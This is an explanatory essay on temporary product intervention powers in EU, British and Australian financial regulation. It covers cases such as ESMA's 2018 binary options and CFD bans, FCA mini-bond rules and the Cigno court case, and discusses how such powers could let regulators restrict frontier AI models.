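# Temporary product intervention powers for frontier AI models

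## What a temporary product intervention power is

A temporary product intervention power lets a regulator ban or restrict a product, or one way of selling it, for a limited period without first proving that a particular firm broke a rule. The ban or restriction ends after that period unless the regulator decides to renew it. The idea comes from financial regulation. Authorities in Britain and the European Union hold such powers over investments, and in 2018 the EU's markets regulator used its power to ban firms from selling ordinary investors binary options, which are all-or-nothing bets on a price.

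Frontier models are the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The financial power was not designed for them, but they can create the situation it addresses, where a product is already on sale, there is credible evidence that it is dangerous, and proof would come too late to prevent the harm. Governments have so far responded to that situation with laws written for other purposes. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that the American order that led the developer Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 was an export-control measure, not part of any regime written for AI.

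Under a product intervention power, firms can sell products without prior approval, which a licensing system would require, and the regulator steps in when something looks wrong. The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, considered licensing products generally but rejected the idea. Its *Product Intervention* (2011) explained that approving every product would take many more staff, delay new products, and push officials towards refusing anything unusual, because buyers and firms would rely on the official sign-off. Licensing is still an option for AI, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses licences for deploying frontier models and possibly for developing them. EU law blurs the distinction a little by letting regulators ban a financial product as a precaution before anyone has sold it, but firms still don't need approval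 to sell a product that hasn't been banned.

To fine a firm, a regulator has to show that it broke an existing rule, and the firm pays only after the damage is done. A product intervention doesn't require proof that any firm broke a rule, and it can bind every seller in a market, including the careful ones. A recall covers goods that customers already have, whereas financial product interventions cover only what firms do after the ban takes effect. If a ban on an AI model worked the same way, it would still cut off existing users who run the model on the developer's computers, because each request is a new supply of the service. It would not stop users who had already downloaded the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because they need nothing more from the developer to run their copy.

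British regulators normally have to hold a public consultation and estimate the costs and benefits before they impose a permanent ban. A temporary product intervention power lets them impose a temporary ban first and do that work later.

### Why financial regulators wanted it

Before the 2008 crisis, British regulators assumed that customers were safe if firms disclosed a product's features honestly and sold it fairly. This approach had a poor record of protecting customers. By 2010 firms had paid about £11.8 billion in compensation for mis-sold pensions and about £3 billion for mortgage endowments, which were investment policies meant to pay off a home loan. Complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service about payment protection insurance rose from 1,832 in 2006–07 to 31,066 two years later.

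The Financial Services Authority drew two lessons. The first was that disclosure did not work as intended, because many customers ignored or misread the documents, and firms that controlled the sale could work around any warning the rules required. The regulator had tried better disclosure and closer attention to selling with one family of risky structured investments, and customers still lost heavily. The second was that a regulator watching the point of sale tends to find a problem after people have lost money, when more firms have entered the market and putting things right costs more. The regulator can't rely on buyers to report problems early, because someone with a bad pension may not discover it for years.

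The 2011 paper therefore proposed intervening earlier, in the design and marketing of products, and listed outright bans among the most radical options. Parliament wrote a temporary version into the Financial Services Act 2012 and gave it to a new regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which took over in April 2013. In the EU, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators could use comparable powers from January 2018.

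Only part of this reasoning applies to frontier AI. The argument about disclosure is mostly about buyers who cannot judge what they buy, but the people harmed by a hacking model are typically not its buyers. The argument about timing applies much better.

### The five working parts

Suppose an outside tester shows a regulator that a newly released model can break into ordinary company networks without human guidance. The tester used the model's public API, the interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The regulator bans anyone from offering the model's autonomous hacking functions through that API for 60 days. The chat app remains available, as does the API for all other uses.

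The trigger is the finding that the law requires before a ban can start. Here it is the tester's demonstration, and it is hard to decide how much more than one demonstration the regulator should need. British law requires very little. Under section 138M of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA may skip consultation if it considers this "necessary or expedient" for advancing its objectives, such as consumer protection. The EU's conditions are stricter. Under the Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2025), ESMA must find a significant concern about investor protection or a threat to markets. It must also find that existing EU rules do not deal with the problem and that national regulators have not dealt with it adequately.

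The regulator must choose a target, meaning exactly what becomes unlawful. The Financial Services Authority (FSA)'s *The FCA's use of temporary product intervention rules* (2013) explained that the British power, which firms tended to call a "product banning power", also let the FCA require a change to one feature, rewrite the marketing, or stop sales to one type of customer. A narrow target does less damage but is harder to define. In 2011 the FSA had warned that firms would design products that copied a banned one but fell technically outside the ban. The "autonomous hacking functions" in the invented order are especially hard to define. An engineer can't remove them as a separate component, because the skills needed to break into a network overlap heavily with those needed to find and repair its faults.

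Temporary product intervention rules in Britain can last at most 12 months. The Financial Services Authority's *The FCA's use of temporary product intervention rules* (2012) explained that a year would give the FCA time to study the problem and consult on a permanent solution if it needed one. Under EU law, a national regulator normally gives its counterparts a month's notice of a ban. In exceptional cases, it can impose an emergency ban on 24 hours' notice, but that ban can last at most three months.

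A review checks whether the ban still makes sense. The FCA can choose whether to conduct one during the ban's term. The FCA Handbook's *Statement of policy with respect to the making of temporary product intervention* (2018) lists what a review would probably cover, including breaches, side effects on other products, attempts at evasion, and new evidence that the harm is unlikely. ESMA must review a ban at least every six months, and after two renewals it may renew for a year at a time. (The three-month limit on ESMA's *Product Intervention* page comes from the older law.) In the 60-day case, reviewers might check at day 30 whether the developer's new filter blocks the tester's method and whether other testers can reproduce the original result.

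The last part of the power is how a ban ends. A ban can lapse, or the regulator can revoke it early, replace it with a permanent rule, or renew it where the law allows. Under the FCA Handbook, the grounds for early revocation include adequate industry standards, evidence that no harm will occur, and side effects that outweigh the benefit. In Britain, the FCA can't extend a ban by reissuing it, because it may not make substantially the same temporary rule again for 12 months after the original term ends. If the permanent rule is late, the product goes back on sale. AI law has few provisions on how restrictions end. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. None gave a complete account of when operation may resume.

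### How a frontier model reaches its users

A ban on a frontier model has to specify the right deployment channels, which differ from the branches, advisers and websites that a bank uses to sell an investment.

A hosted app is a website or phone app whose model runs on computers the developer controls. An API lets another company build the model into its own product, so users may not know which model they are using. A cloud reseller offers the model to its own customers from its own data centres, which puts a second company, with its own contracts, between the developer and the user.

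Staged access means that the developer gives a model, or a less restricted version of it, to selected partners first. Anthropic did this in 2026. According to Perez, it gave Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. It released the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. This arrangement suggests that a regulator could order a developer to limit a released model to trusted partners without shutting it down, much as the FCA can stop sales to the general public while still allowing sales to professional investors.

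The remaining channel is downloadable weights. The developer puts the trained model online, sometimes under a licence that limits its use, and anyone with enough computing power can run it. A later order to the developer cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

One model is often available through several of these channels at once. The hypothetical 60-day ban covers the public API but not resellers, so an attacker could buy the same functions from a cloud company the next day.

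### Speed, legal durability and capture

Such a power has to pass three tests. One is speed, measured both from the first credible warning to a binding restriction and from the decision to its effect. The EU's normal month of notice may be short enough for an investment that loses people money over years, but it is far too long for a hacking function that anyone can call over the internet. For a hosted model, the order would have to come within days of the warning and take effect within hours. For downloadable weights, it would have to come before release, because acting quickly afterwards achieves very little.

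Legal durability is whether a ban, and the power behind it, survives a court challenge and a change of government. A ban is durable if judges examine the evidence and uphold it. If it lapses before a judge reviews it, its durability is untested. The power is durable if the next government keeps it and uses it on the same terms. In 2013 the Financial Services Authority told worried firms that they could challenge temporary rules in the same ways as any other rule. It predicted that courts would bear in mind that Parliament wanted prompt action, but it was on the side that would have to defend those cases.

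Capture is the use of a public power to serve the regulated industry, a rival firm or the officials in charge instead of the public. A captured regulator can keep deciding that it lacks enough evidence to act against a dominant developer, or readily find enough against a firm that has annoyed a minister. Its decisions would show that it had avoided capture if it treated similar models with similar evidence alike, published its reasons, and ended restrictions when the evidence no longer supported them. EU financial law contains some protections against capture. A national regulator must publish the evidence for a ban, must not discriminate against services from other member states, and must immediately explain in public any decision that goes against ESMA's opinion.

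These tests conflict. Notice, consultation and published evidence make a ban fairer and easier to defend, but they all take time. With AI, publishing the evidence for a hacking ban could also teach people how to hack, a problem that finance hardly has.

### The argument for and the argument against

The main argument for the power is that it lets a regulator act under uncertainty, provided it justifies the action later. Anderljung and colleagues explain why uncertainty is normal with frontier models. Dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and escape notice, and the risk from a released model can change as people find new ways to get more out of it. Even good testing before release therefore can't rule out every risk, and a regulator who waits for proof may act only after people have been harmed. The time limit reduces the damage from a mistaken intervention. If the tester in the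 invented case was wrong, the developer loses one function on one channel for 60 days.

Some evidence suggests that powers to stop AI systems are scarce where people need them. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of them. Where someone could have stopped the system and nobody did, either legal authority or technical capacity was missing. Two language models coded the incidents, so the proportions are approximate. The breakdown by type of harm also supports a new power less strongly than the overall figure does. The gap was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, but mostly technical for physical harms and for agentic systems (AI that takes actions by itself). Autonomous hacking falls in the agentic group, where a legal power alone would often have made no difference.

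Opponents object that the powers are both easy to invoke and easy to renew. Britain's Financial Services Authority described the legal threshold for its successor to act as low, said that it required neither urgency nor promptness, and declined to fix in advance any level of harm that would justify a ban. Some firms answered that officials would be acting on perceived risk instead of evidence. Most of those that commented on innovation expected it to suffer, partly because nobody would want to be first to market with an unfamiliar product. The regulator replied that the innovation most at risk was the kind that brings customers no benefit. That reply is weak, because the regulator would have to judge whether a product was of that kind when it knew least about it. The worry is greater for AI because rivals overtake frontier models within months, so a 12-month ban, though temporary in law,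 could last for a model's entire useful commercial life.

Britain forbids the renewal of temporary measures, while the EU permits it, with reviews in between. ESMA found those reviews a burden. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, it asked for temporary measures to last 18 months, or for the European Commission to make them permanent. A supporter of the power can take this as a sign that renewal took enough work to be a real check, while a critic can see a regulator asking to be relieved of the one duty that kept its bans temporary. How much renewal limits a ban depends on what the regulator must show. If it needs new evidence each time, it has to keep investigating, but if it can rely on the original suspicion again, a ban can run for years on a single test result. After 60 days, the regulator in the invented case may still not know whether the tester was right, and supporters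 and critics disagree about what the law should let it do then.

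## Three-month bans on binary options and leveraged contracts in the European Union

ESMA has used its temporary power during only one period, from July 2018 to July 2019, against two products that brokers sold to the public online. A binary option pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens, such as gold costing more at 3 p.m. than at 11 a.m., and nothing if it doesn't. Some expired within minutes. With a contract for difference (CFD), the holder receives or pays the change in the price of a share, currency or other asset without owning it. Most CFDs are leveraged, meaning the client puts down a small deposit, called margin, and takes the gain or loss on a much larger sum.

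ESMA banned the sale of binary options to retail clients (the law's term for ordinary investors) and restricted the sale of CFDs to them. Each measure initially ran for three months. ESMA renewed both three times, so they lasted a year.

### What Article 40 required

The power comes from Article 40 of the Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation (MiFIR). ESMA must find a serious threat that nobody else is dealing with. Under the original text of *Regulation (EU) No 600/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), a ban's harm to investors or market efficiency must also not be disproportionate to its benefits, and the ban must not create a risk of regulatory arbitrage, where business moves to a place or product that the rule doesn't reach. The EU's Court of Justice upheld a related ESMA power, over short selling, in 2014.

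ESMA must notify national regulators before it acts, but Article 40 doesn't require it to consult the public. A ban binds sellers in every member state directly and overrides earlier national measures.

Under the original time limit, ESMA had to review a ban at least every three months. If ESMA did not renew the ban, it expired and the product went back on sale.

### The evidence against the two products

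ESMA's *Additional information on the agreed product intervention measures* (2018) based the case against CFDs on studies of client accounts by national regulators, including those of Spain, France, Ireland, Poland and Britain. In these studies, 74 to 89 per cent of retail accounts lost money, and average losses per investor ranged from €1,600 to €29,000. Some brokers offered leverage of up to 500:1. With that leverage, a client who deposits €1,000 takes the gain or loss on €500,000, and a price move of 0.2 per cent against the client uses up the deposit.

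ESMA capped leverage according to how sharply each kind of asset tends to move in price.

| Asset the CFD follows | Highest leverage allowed | Adverse price move equal to the whole deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Major currency pairs | 30:1 | 3.3% |
| Other currency pairs, gold, major share indices | 20:1 | 5% |
| Other commodities and share indices | 10:1 | 10% |
| Single shares and anything not listed elsewhere | 5:1 | 20% |
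| Cryptocurrencies | 2:1 | 50% |

Brokers also had to close a client's positions once the account fell to half the required margin, and they could not pursue clients for more than their accounts held. ESMA banned bonuses for trading and made each broker publish the percentage of its retail accounts that lost money.

ESMA reported that national regulators had also found consistent losses on retail clients' binary options accounts, but in its published explanation it justified the ban mainly by the product's design. The buyer's expected return was negative, so people who traded more were more likely to lose overall. The broker usually took the other side of the bet and set the price, which gave it a reason to cheat. Ordinary options can protect an investor against a price change, but ESMA found no such use for binary ones. It concluded that only a ban would work for binary options, whereas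 it could make CFDs less dangerous by changing some of their features.

A regulator will not have years of customer records for a newly released AI model. It would have to argue from what the model does and who gains from it, as ESMA did about the design of binary options, and support that argument with whatever tests exist.

Some firms objected that a few badly behaved brokers had caused the harm and that ESMA should have acted against those brokers rather than the whole market. ESMA replied that high leverage and poor protection against debts were common across the European CFD market. This is a good answer when every seller offers much the same product. It would be weaker for frontier models if only some developers had effective safeguards, because a ban on the whole class would also punish the careful developers.

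### From warning to ban

National regulators acted before ESMA did. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, restricted CFDs on 8 May 2017 (*General Administrative Act pursuant to Article 42 of Regulation (EU) No 600/2014*, 2019). ESMA published statements on CFDs and binary options on 29 June and 15 December 2017. In a Q&A for investors, ESMA (2018) explained that it had not acted sooner because its power to intervene began only on 3 January 2018.

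ESMA's call for evidence ran from 18 January to 5 February and drew about 18,500 responses, the most ESMA had ever received, although some people responded more than once. Many individuals opposed the leverage caps. ESMA kept the caps but changed the rule on closing positions so that brokers would apply it to a client's whole account instead of to each contract. Its board agreed the measures on 23 March, and ESMA announced them on 27 March, formally adopted them on 22 May and published them on 1 June. The ban on binary options took effect on 2 July and the CFD restrictions on 1 August.

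ESMA banned binary options 368 days after the June 2017 statement and restricted CFDs 398 days after it. These measures came 180 and 210 days, respectively, after the intervention power began. The first warnings came before the statement, since ESMA later wrote that it and national regulators had been worried about these products for many years.

Much of this time passed after ESMA's board agreed to the measures. ESMA had spent the 64 days since its public call collecting and weighing evidence. Formal adoption took another 60 days, while translators put the measures into every official EU language. Publication took ten more days, and firms then had one month to prepare for the binary options ban and two months for the CFD rules.

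An AI regulator could avoid most of the later delay, because an order to one developer would not require two dozen translations or two months of preparation. It would also have to avoid giving the long public notice that ESMA gave. Brokers knew of the binary options ban 97 days before it began, and the same notice of a ban on a hacking function would give attackers that long to use it. The 64 days ESMA spent gathering evidence would be harder to shorten, since even that pace depended partly on studies national regulators had already done.

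### What the renewals examined

| | Binary options | CFDs |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 July 2018 | 1 August 2018 |
| First renewal | 2 October 2018 | 1 November 2018 |
| Second renewal | 2 January 2019 | 1 February 2019 |
| Third renewal | 2 April 2019 | 1 May 2019 |
| Last day in force | 1 July 2019 | 31 July 2019 |

ESMA narrowed its ban on binary options at the first renewal. *Decision (EU) 2018/1466* (2018) exempted products that ran for at least 90 days, came with an approved prospectus, and left the broker with no stake in whether the client won. According to the decision, new information showed that these products were unlikely to cause the same harm. BaFin had received no complaints about one of them, the inline warrant. ESMA also exempted products whose lower payout at least returned the client's money.

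The first CFD renewal changed much less. Some advertising services allowed too few characters for the compulsory risk warning, so ESMA's *Decision (EU) 2018/1636* (2018) added a shorter one with a link to the full text. ESMA adopted the second renewal in January 2019 and agreed the third in March, both without changes.

ESMA had little time to gather evidence before the first renewals, so each decision relied on a single month of experience. It adopted the binary options renewal 81 days after the ban began, using a survey of national regulators that compared July 2018 with July 2017. It adopted the CFD renewal 83 days after those restrictions began, comparing August 2018 with August 2017.

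The survey gave ESMA new facts about compliance, client numbers and evasion. But on the central question of whether the products were still a serious threat, ESMA relied on its original finding in both first renewals and stated that it had obtained no evidence contradicting it. In effect, anyone who wanted the ban to end had to supply evidence against that finding. ESMA had little choice with binary options, because an effective ban prevents the harm that would provide new evidence.

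ESMA examined side effects less thoroughly. In both decisions, it reported that firms outside the EU were approaching EU clients, then concluded in one sentence, for the reasons given in the original decision, that renewal created no risk of regulatory arbitrage. The duty to consider that risk exists to make the regulator examine where business goes, and ESMA had just learned that some was leaving the EU. That duty applies even if, as ESMA could answer, such approaches were already illegal.

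Renewing a ban on an AI model would need a stricter standard than renewing one on binary options, because a developer can change a model's filters in days, while a binary option stays the same from one quarter to the next. The regulator could repeat the original test on the current version of the model, which would give it new evidence even while the ban was working.

### What happened to trading and losses

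ESMA's *Technical Advice to the Commission on the effects of product intervention measures* (2020) reports that no authorised retail market in binary options remained in the EU. For CFDs, the number of retail accounts, trading volume and the money in clients' accounts all fell from a year earlier. Clients' average trading costs also fell significantly. Brokers closed fewer positions automatically, fewer accounts fell below zero, and the negative balances were smaller.

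The share of accounts in profit stayed roughly the same. This is consistent with a leverage cap, which limits how much a client can lose on a bad bet but doesn't make bad bets less likely.

ESMA reported only the direction of most of these changes. It published no estimate of the total losses its measures prevented or count of complaints before and after. The comparison also had no control group. Cryptocurrency prices had risen sharply in August 2017, which made that month unusually profitable, and the mix of clients had changed by the following year. The results are good evidence that the regulated market shrank and that extreme losses became rarer, but not of how much money the public kept, because some clients who left the regulated market had gone elsewhere.

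### Where the clients went

ESMA's restrictions covered only retail clients, so experienced investors could avoid them by becoming professional clients. EU law lets these investors request professional status in writing, though it brings fewer protections. In its questions and answers, ESMA told investors who wanted to avoid the new limits to consider whether they could and should apply. National regulators then reported more professional clients for both binary options and CFDs, and ESMA found brokers advertising the change of status. The increase for binary options was small compared with the earlier number of retail clients. ESMA did not publish a figure for CFDs, although its advisory group of industry and consumer representatives asked for more information about the increase.

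Brokers also offered to move clients' accounts to sister companies outside the EU, where the caps did not apply. A foreign firm without EU authorisation may serve an EU client only if the client approaches it entirely on their own initiative, so a broker that suggested the move had a weak legal basis for it, though it could be hard to prove who had suggested it. ESMA published a warning about both practices on 12 July 2019, less than three weeks before its CFD restrictions expired. France's markets regulator, the AMF, mentioned the account transfers when it made its own permanent CFD rules that summer.

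In September 2019, ESMA asked for evidence about the effects of the measures and received only ten replies, eight of them from firms and industry associations. Several confirmed that clients had moved to unregulated or foreign brokers. The regulated firms had a reason to stress this because they were losing the customers, but national regulators had independently reported much the same thing.

Both routes have close equivalents in AI. If a ban exempts vetted security researchers, a developer that earns money from each customer has a reason to vet leniently. A regulator could reduce that risk by approving the exempt users itself, though this would take longer. Stopping users from switching to a foreign model would be much harder, because they would need only a new account with a different company.

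### Why ESMA wanted more than three months

National regulators have a separate power under MiFIR to make permanent rules, and the year of ESMA's temporary measures gave them time to use it. ESMA issued its first opinions on their plans on 26 March 2019, the day its board agreed the last CFD renewal. ESMA let its own measures lapse because the national ones were at least as strict, as LeapRate's *ESMA will not renew the temporary restriction* (2019) reported. Britain, then still in the EU, made permanent rules at this stage, and Australia later restricted CFDs too.

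The handover to national regulators was slow and not quite complete. ESMA had issued 51 opinions on national measures by February 2020, many of them on rules that copied its own. ESMA's *Product Intervention* page dates its opinion on Cyprus's CFD rules to 27 September 2019, 58 days after the EU restrictions ended. Many brokers are based in Cyprus, but they still had to follow German rules when they sold to Germans, so any gap mattered most for clients in countries that had not yet adopted their own rules.

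In its 2020 advice, ESMA complained that the three-month cycle was burdensome, because each review required data from across the EU, time to analyse it, and another round of translation. ESMA also argued that a significant concern would rarely disappear within even six months, since little was likely to change in that time. It therefore argued for 18-month or permanent measures. Industry was divided. One association complained that firms couldn't plan or budget around a three-month rule, while other firms worried that repeated renewals would make a temporary power permanent in practice.

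ESMA's argument is convincing for an investment whose terms never change, but less so for frontier models, because six months is long enough for a developer to fix a fault or for several rivals to release equally capable models. A short limit suits AI better, provided the regulator can finish a review within it. ESMA's experience suggests that finishing in time depends on having the tests and staff ready before the ban begins.

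ESMA must now review a ban every six months and can later renew it yearly. Lawmakers had already agreed this schedule when ESMA wrote its advice, and it applied from January 2022. An 18-month ban would need two renewals under this schedule, compared with five under the old one. Before moving to yearly renewals, ESMA must analyse the ban's effect on consumers, which is more than the 2018 decisions did. Under ESMA's governing regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, a member state can also ask ESMA to reconsider a ban.

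The amendment also removed a safeguard from Article 40, the sentence under which a ban expired if ESMA failed to renew it (current text on EUR-Lex). The power is still called temporary and the article still refers to renewals, but when a ban ends now seems to depend on the date ESMA writes into each decision. A law for AI would be safer with the old sentence, because a ban would then end even if the regulator was slow, distracted or unwilling to admit a mistake.

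### Turbo certificates and prediction markets

ESMA's overview lists no Article 40 measure after 2019. National regulators have continued to use their own power, and the most important recent case concerns turbo certificates, a product that ESMA left out of its 2018 measures. These are leveraged bets that expire almost worthless when the underlying asset's price touches a set level. ESMA recognised that they resembled CFDs and promised to monitor them. In 2019, one firm responding to its call for evidence said CFD clients might move to them.

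BaFin studied about 113 million German trades in turbos from 2019 to 2023. ESMA's *On the product intervention measures relating to turbos* (2025) reports that 74.2 per cent of the roughly 543,000 clients lost money, and that their combined losses exceeded €3.4 billion. The number of people trading turbos in a year more than doubled over the period. The average leverage of turbos when issued was 46, higher than ESMA had allowed for any CFD. Some of these clients may have moved from CFDs, but BaFin did not measure how many, and the growth could have other causes.

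BaFin announced its plan for turbo certificates in June 2025 and published the final rules that October. They require a risk warning, prohibit bonuses, and make clients pass a six-question test that they may repeat as often as the broker allows. They set no limit on leverage. BaFin first gave firms three months to comply and extended this to eight after they commented, setting a deadline of 16 June 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *BaFin on Turbo Certificates*. The rules are permanent, and BaFin did not use the emergency procedure. They also bind foreign firms that sell to clients in Germany. Luxembourg's regulator, the CSSF, reminded its own firms of this in *BaFin product intervention regarding turbo certificates* (2026).

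Prediction markets sell event contracts, which pay a fixed sum if, for example, inflation passes a certain level. ESMA's *On the application of the national product intervention measures on binary options*, published on 3 July 2026, explains that the permanent national bans on binary options can apply to some of these contracts. Whether a contract is a financial instrument depends on the subject of its question, and those that are count as derivatives, which the bans can cover. PwC Legal points out that every member state now has such a ban and that ESMA's statement created no new law.

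ESMA could respond to prediction markets without a new ban because its 2018 definition of a binary option described how the product pays out, whatever the seller calls it. A ban on an AI capability would similarly need to define the capability by what a model can do in a specified test. If the ban named only the model, the developer could avoid it by releasing a slightly different version under another name.

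## Time-limited financial product rules in Britain and Australia

ESMA could keep renewing its three-month bans for as long as the threat lasted. Britain's regulator can make temporary rules that last longer than that, but it cannot renew them. Australia's regulator can intervene for 18 months, and needs a government minister's approval to continue after that.

### Britain's single year

Section 137D of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the FCA ban authorised firms (those with its permission to do financial business) from making specified kinds of agreement or doing anything that might lead customers into one. The FCA can also make a contract that breaks the ban unenforceable and require firms to return the customer's money. That remedy would do little for victims of a hacking model, because they usually have no contract with the seller.

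Section 138M lets the FCA skip public consultation, but under the FCA Handbook a committee still recommends the rule to the FCA's Board, which considers it at its next scheduled meeting or, in an emergency, at a special one. The FCA must also consult the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers.

Under the Act's *Rules and Guidance*, the 12-month bar on repeating a temporary rule starts only when the rule's original term ends, even if the FCA revokes it early. This gives the FCA a reason to leave a doubtful ban in place. If it revoked a 12-month rule after two months because firms seemed to have fixed the problem, and the fix then failed, it couldn't bring the rule back without consultation until 22 months after the revocation. A shorter term would help, but a regulator that banned an AI model's hacking functions for 60 days would still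 have to wait a year after the term ended before it could repeat the ban. A developer could release several new versions with the same fault in that time.

### Contingent convertible bonds

The FCA first used the power in 2014, on contingent convertible securities, known as CoCos. These are bonds whose holders lose some or all of their money, or receive shares instead, if the issuer's capital falls too low. The FCA allowed sales only to professional investors and to wealthy or experienced individuals. The British market was at an early stage, and the FCA acted because it worried that low interest rates would tempt ordinary savers to buy a product they couldn't assess.

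The FCA published the rules on 5 August and they took effect on 1 October. In *Restrictions in relation to the retail distribution of contingent convertible instruments* (2014), the FCA admitted that rules made without consultation might have unintended consequences, and asked for comments before the rules came into force. It also had to correct its announcement, which had described only one of the types of contingent convertible instrument that mutual societies could issue.

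The FCA opened a consultation on permanent rules in October 2014. According to its *Restrictions on the retail distribution of regulatory capital instruments* (2015), those rules started on 1 October 2015, the day the temporary ones expired. The power worked as Parliament intended, though this was an easy case. The market was so new that nobody can say how much money the restriction saved.

### Mini-bonds and the warnings about London Capital & Finance

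Mini-bonds were a much harder case, because the public had already bought them. A mini-bond is a loan from an investor to a company that is usually difficult to sell on. The FCA banned the mass marketing of "speculative" mini-bonds, where the company uses the money to lend to others, invest in other businesses, or buy or develop property. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA announces temporary intervention on the marketing of speculative mini-bonds* (2019), the FCA announced the ban on 26 November 2019, 36 days before it took effect on 1 January 2020. The FCA estimated in *Temporary intervention on the marketing of speculative mini-bonds to retail investors* that at least 11,000 people held such investments, with perhaps £25,000 each.

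The best-known seller, London Capital & Finance (LCF), went into administration (a form of insolvency) on 30 January 2019, ten months before the announcement. It had raised more than £237 million from 11,625 people. Its administrators later estimated that investors might recover as little as 25 per cent of their money from the company's assets.

The FCA had received warnings about LCF years earlier. FX News Group's *FCA under fire for failures of LCF regulation* reports that the official investigation, led by Dame Elizabeth Gloster, found that the FCA failed to respond to repeated allegations of fraud or serious irregularity. One person made at least 15 calls between 15 July 2016 and 22 February 2018. FCA staff arrived unannounced at LCF's offices on 10 December 2018, 878 days after the first of those calls. The general marketing ban took effect 387 days after the visit.

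The duty to consult caused none of the delay before the visit. The FCA had held its temporary power since 2013, but it used a different power against LCF, one that let it stop a single firm from issuing promotions. The *Gloster Report* blamed the FCA's handling of the information it had, including deficient policies for responding to outside warnings. The FCA's financial promotions team knew that LCF repeatedly broke the advertising rules but treated each breach separately. The report concluded that faster action in late 2018 would have kept further money out of LCF, but did not estimate how much investors would have saved if the FCA had acted on the earlier warnings.

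A temporary ban on mini-bonds in 2016 might not have been the right response to LCF, since the main allegation was fraud, which was already illegal. But the case shows that an emergency power achieves little if nobody considers the warnings together. An AI regulator would receive reports from outside testers, users and rival developers, many of them wrong, and would need dedicated staff to check them within days and compare them with each other.

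The mini-bond ban covered only unlisted securities, so some issuers soon obtained stock-exchange listings for bonds that hardly traded and promoted those to the public instead. The FCA can amend a temporary rule if it keeps the same end date, but it chose to deal with listed bonds in the permanent rule. It proposed that rule on 18 June 2020 and brought it into force on 1 January 2021. Issuers could therefore keep promoting these bonds to the public for 197 days after the proposal.

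The permanent rule began the day after the temporary one ended. The FCA's *High-risk investments* (2020) dates the final policy to 10 December 2020, only three weeks before the temporary rule expired.

Section 137D also reaches only authorised firms, a weakness that was harder to fix. Mini-bond issuers were usually unauthorised, and an exemption in financial advertising law let them approach wealthy or self-described sophisticated investors without involving an authorised firm. Since April 2026, separate regulations have let the FCA make temporary rules for unauthorised sellers of one group of products, called consumer composite investments. An AI law copied from section 137D would bind almost nobody, because developers don't need a financial regulator's permission, or usually anyone's, to offer a model. The law would instead have to specify which developers, resellers and hosts it covered.

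### Australia's power and its limits

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) gained its product intervention power on 6 April 2019. A government-commissioned inquiry had recommended the power in 2014, reasoning that acting early could prevent more harm than waiting for a firm to break a rule. ASIC may act when it is satisfied that a product has caused, or is likely to cause, "significant detriment" to retail clients. It must consider the nature and extent of the harm, including financial losses, and how the harm affects those clients. A product can meet the test even if its seller has obeyed every disclosure rule.

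ASIC must consult the people an order is likely to affect, which it can do by publishing its proposal online and inviting comments. ASIC (2020) presented this duty as one of the power's important checks. Allens' *RG 272 bringing order through product intervention* (2020) points out that an order made without consultation is still valid, so the check is legally weak. In an emergency, ASIC could breach the duty and still enforce a ban, and people who disobey an order can go to prison.

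An order lasts for up to 18 months, but ASIC can extend it or make it permanent with the minister's approval. To do so, ASIC must also send the minister a report and hold whatever further consultation it considers reasonably practicable, according to Money Management's *Companies can expect to be named by ASIC on product intervention*. ASIC's first order covered short-term credit. It later used the power against the two products that ESMA had restricted in 2018, CFDs and binary options. It made the CFD order in October 2020, and the order took effect on 29 March 2021. The ban on binary options followed later that year, and ASIC has since extended both.

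### The loan with two contracts

Australia's National Credit Code exempts loans of up to 62 days from its borrower protections if the lender's fees are no more than 5 per cent of the amount borrowed and the annual interest rate is no more than 24 per cent. Some lenders met these limits by splitting the transaction between two companies. One made the loan and charged a small fee, while an associated company arranged it under a separate contract and charged much more, for example to provide the money at once instead of after an application that was said to take two weeks.

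ASIC tried to stop this through the courts in 2014. It argued that Teleloans, the lender Finance & Loans Direct and their customers had in effect made a single credit contract, to which the Code applied, but it lost in 2015. Those companies stopped using the model anyway, but in 2016 Cigno and the lender Gold-Silver Standard Finance set up a similar one.

In *Cigno Pty Ltd v Australian Securities and Investments Commission* (2020), the Federal Court of Australia described a customer on unemployment benefit who borrowed A$120. The lender charged A$6, the 5 per cent maximum under the exemption. Cigno charged a A$90 "financial supply fee" and A$5.95 a week to keep the account, which brought the planned repayments to A$263.60. She defaulted immediately, and further charges raised her debt to A$1,189, nearly ten times the loan.

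ASIC published its proposal on 9 July 2019 and made the order on 12 September. The order still allowed short loans, but required the two companies' combined fees to stay within the limit that the Code set for the lender alone. It also bound the companies' directors, and it applied to anyone who used the model, partly to stop firms from avoiding it by closing and reopening under another name.

### What Cigno argued and why it lost

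ASIC (2020) reports that on 20 September 2019, six days after the order came into force, Cigno asked the Federal Court to quash it. Cigno argued that ASIC had misread its power, and did not ask the court to decide whether the fees were fair.

Cigno's main argument was that the law required the harm to result from a financial product. The loan was a financial product but was cheap, and the expensive part was Cigno's service contract, which was not a financial product. Cigno said ASIC had therefore found that a "lending model" caused harm without asking whether the loans did. It also argued that a law interfering with freedom of contract should be read narrowly, and that ASIC could not make an order against a "class" of products when only one company was offering such a loan.

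Justice Stewart rejected all of this on 15 April 2020. The law allowed ASIC to restrict conduct "in relation to" a product, which covers more than the product's own features. The statute gave the example of an order that clients receive personal advice before they buy. Such an order makes sense only if the harm can depend on how a firm sells the product. The government's explanation of the bill also listed "inappropriate distribution" among the sources of harm. The judge held that it was enough that the harm would not have occurred if lenders had not offered the loans in those circumstances. A class is a category, so it can have one member or none yet, and in any case Teleloans had used the same model before.

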